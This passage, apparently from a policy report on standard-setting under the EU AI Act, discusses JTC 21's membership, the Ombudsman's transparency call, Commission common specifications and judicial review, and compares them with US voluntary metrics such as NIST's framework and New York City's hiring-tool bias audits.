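**Wider participation** would bring other interests into the drafting. ETUC represents workers in JTC 21, and the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to the quality management standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. Such groups can object to a weak requirement before it becomes official, but national standards bodies hold the votes. In *Bias Baked In* (2025), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than half of JTC 21's members came from companies or consultancies. Small groups of already active experts are unlikely to correct that imbalance.

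Outsiders also need to know what the committee is doing. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, investigates complaints about EU institutions. Her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) describes a complainant who was preparing a report on AI standards and had asked the Commission which transparency rules apply to CEN and CENELEC and how varied the expertise in JTC 21 is. On 27 November 2026 Anjinho called on the Commission to improve transparency. She cannot compel it to act, and the first standard already had legal effect by then.

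**Common specifications** are requirements the Commission writes itself. Article 41 of the Act allows them when suitable standards are missing or late, or when the standards do too little to protect fundamental rights. Following them gives the same presumption of conformity, and a company that chooses another method must show that its method is at least as good. Unlike a standards committee, the Commission answers to the European Parliament, but it has fewer engineers and would probably consult many of the same experts.

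The best use of this power would be to divide the work as the law does for petrol pumps, where the directive sets the permitted error and technical documents describe how to test for it. JTC 21 could specify how to measure the share of deserving pupils who fail, including how many essays to use and how to check the examiners' own marks. After a public debate, the Commission could then set the highest acceptable share for exams that decide university entry. It would have to set a separate limit for each important use, which is slow, but it could start with the uses where errors harm people most.

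**Judicial review** lets people challenge the result. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a case about faulty building material under a Dublin youth centre, the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that it can interpret them. In 2024 it ruled that two non-profit organisations were entitled to free access to harmonised standards, mainly on toy safety, because people need to know the rules that affect them. Both rulings make it harder to treat such standards as purely private documents.

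Courts are still a weak safeguard against a badly chosen threshold. Someone who wants a court to annul the Commission's decision to cite a standard normally has about two months to sue and must show that the decision affects them directly, which a future exam candidate could hardly do. Judges are also better able to decide whether a standard omits something the Act requires than whether 2% is a better limit than 3%. If the standard contains no limit, they have even less to review until a pupil brings a case about her own mark.

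### Voluntary metrics in the United States

An American company that sells exam-marking software chooses its own metrics and thresholds under NIST's voluntary risk framework, much as it would under the European drafts. But a European provider will break the law if it never sets a threshold, or if it sells a system whose remaining risks it has not judged acceptable. The American company can drop a metric that gives an embarrassing result, though it also has less reason to choose an easy threshold, because it would not be fined for missing a hard one.

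Some American laws make metrics compulsory. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the women's ratio is 0.8. The city sets no minimum ratio, but because it prescribes the formula, job applicants can compare employers. The AI Act's accuracy rules prescribe neither a formula nor a minimum, so the makers of two exam programs could each declare "95% accuracy" and mean different things by it.

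A voluntary framework can also gain legal force when a law refers to it. A Texas statute passed in 2025 gives companies accused of certain violations a possible defence if they found the problem through an internal review and substantially comply with a recognised risk framework. One framework that qualifies is the "most recent version" of NIST's guidance on generative AI. When NIST revises that guidance, the conditions for the defence change without a vote in the Texas legislature.
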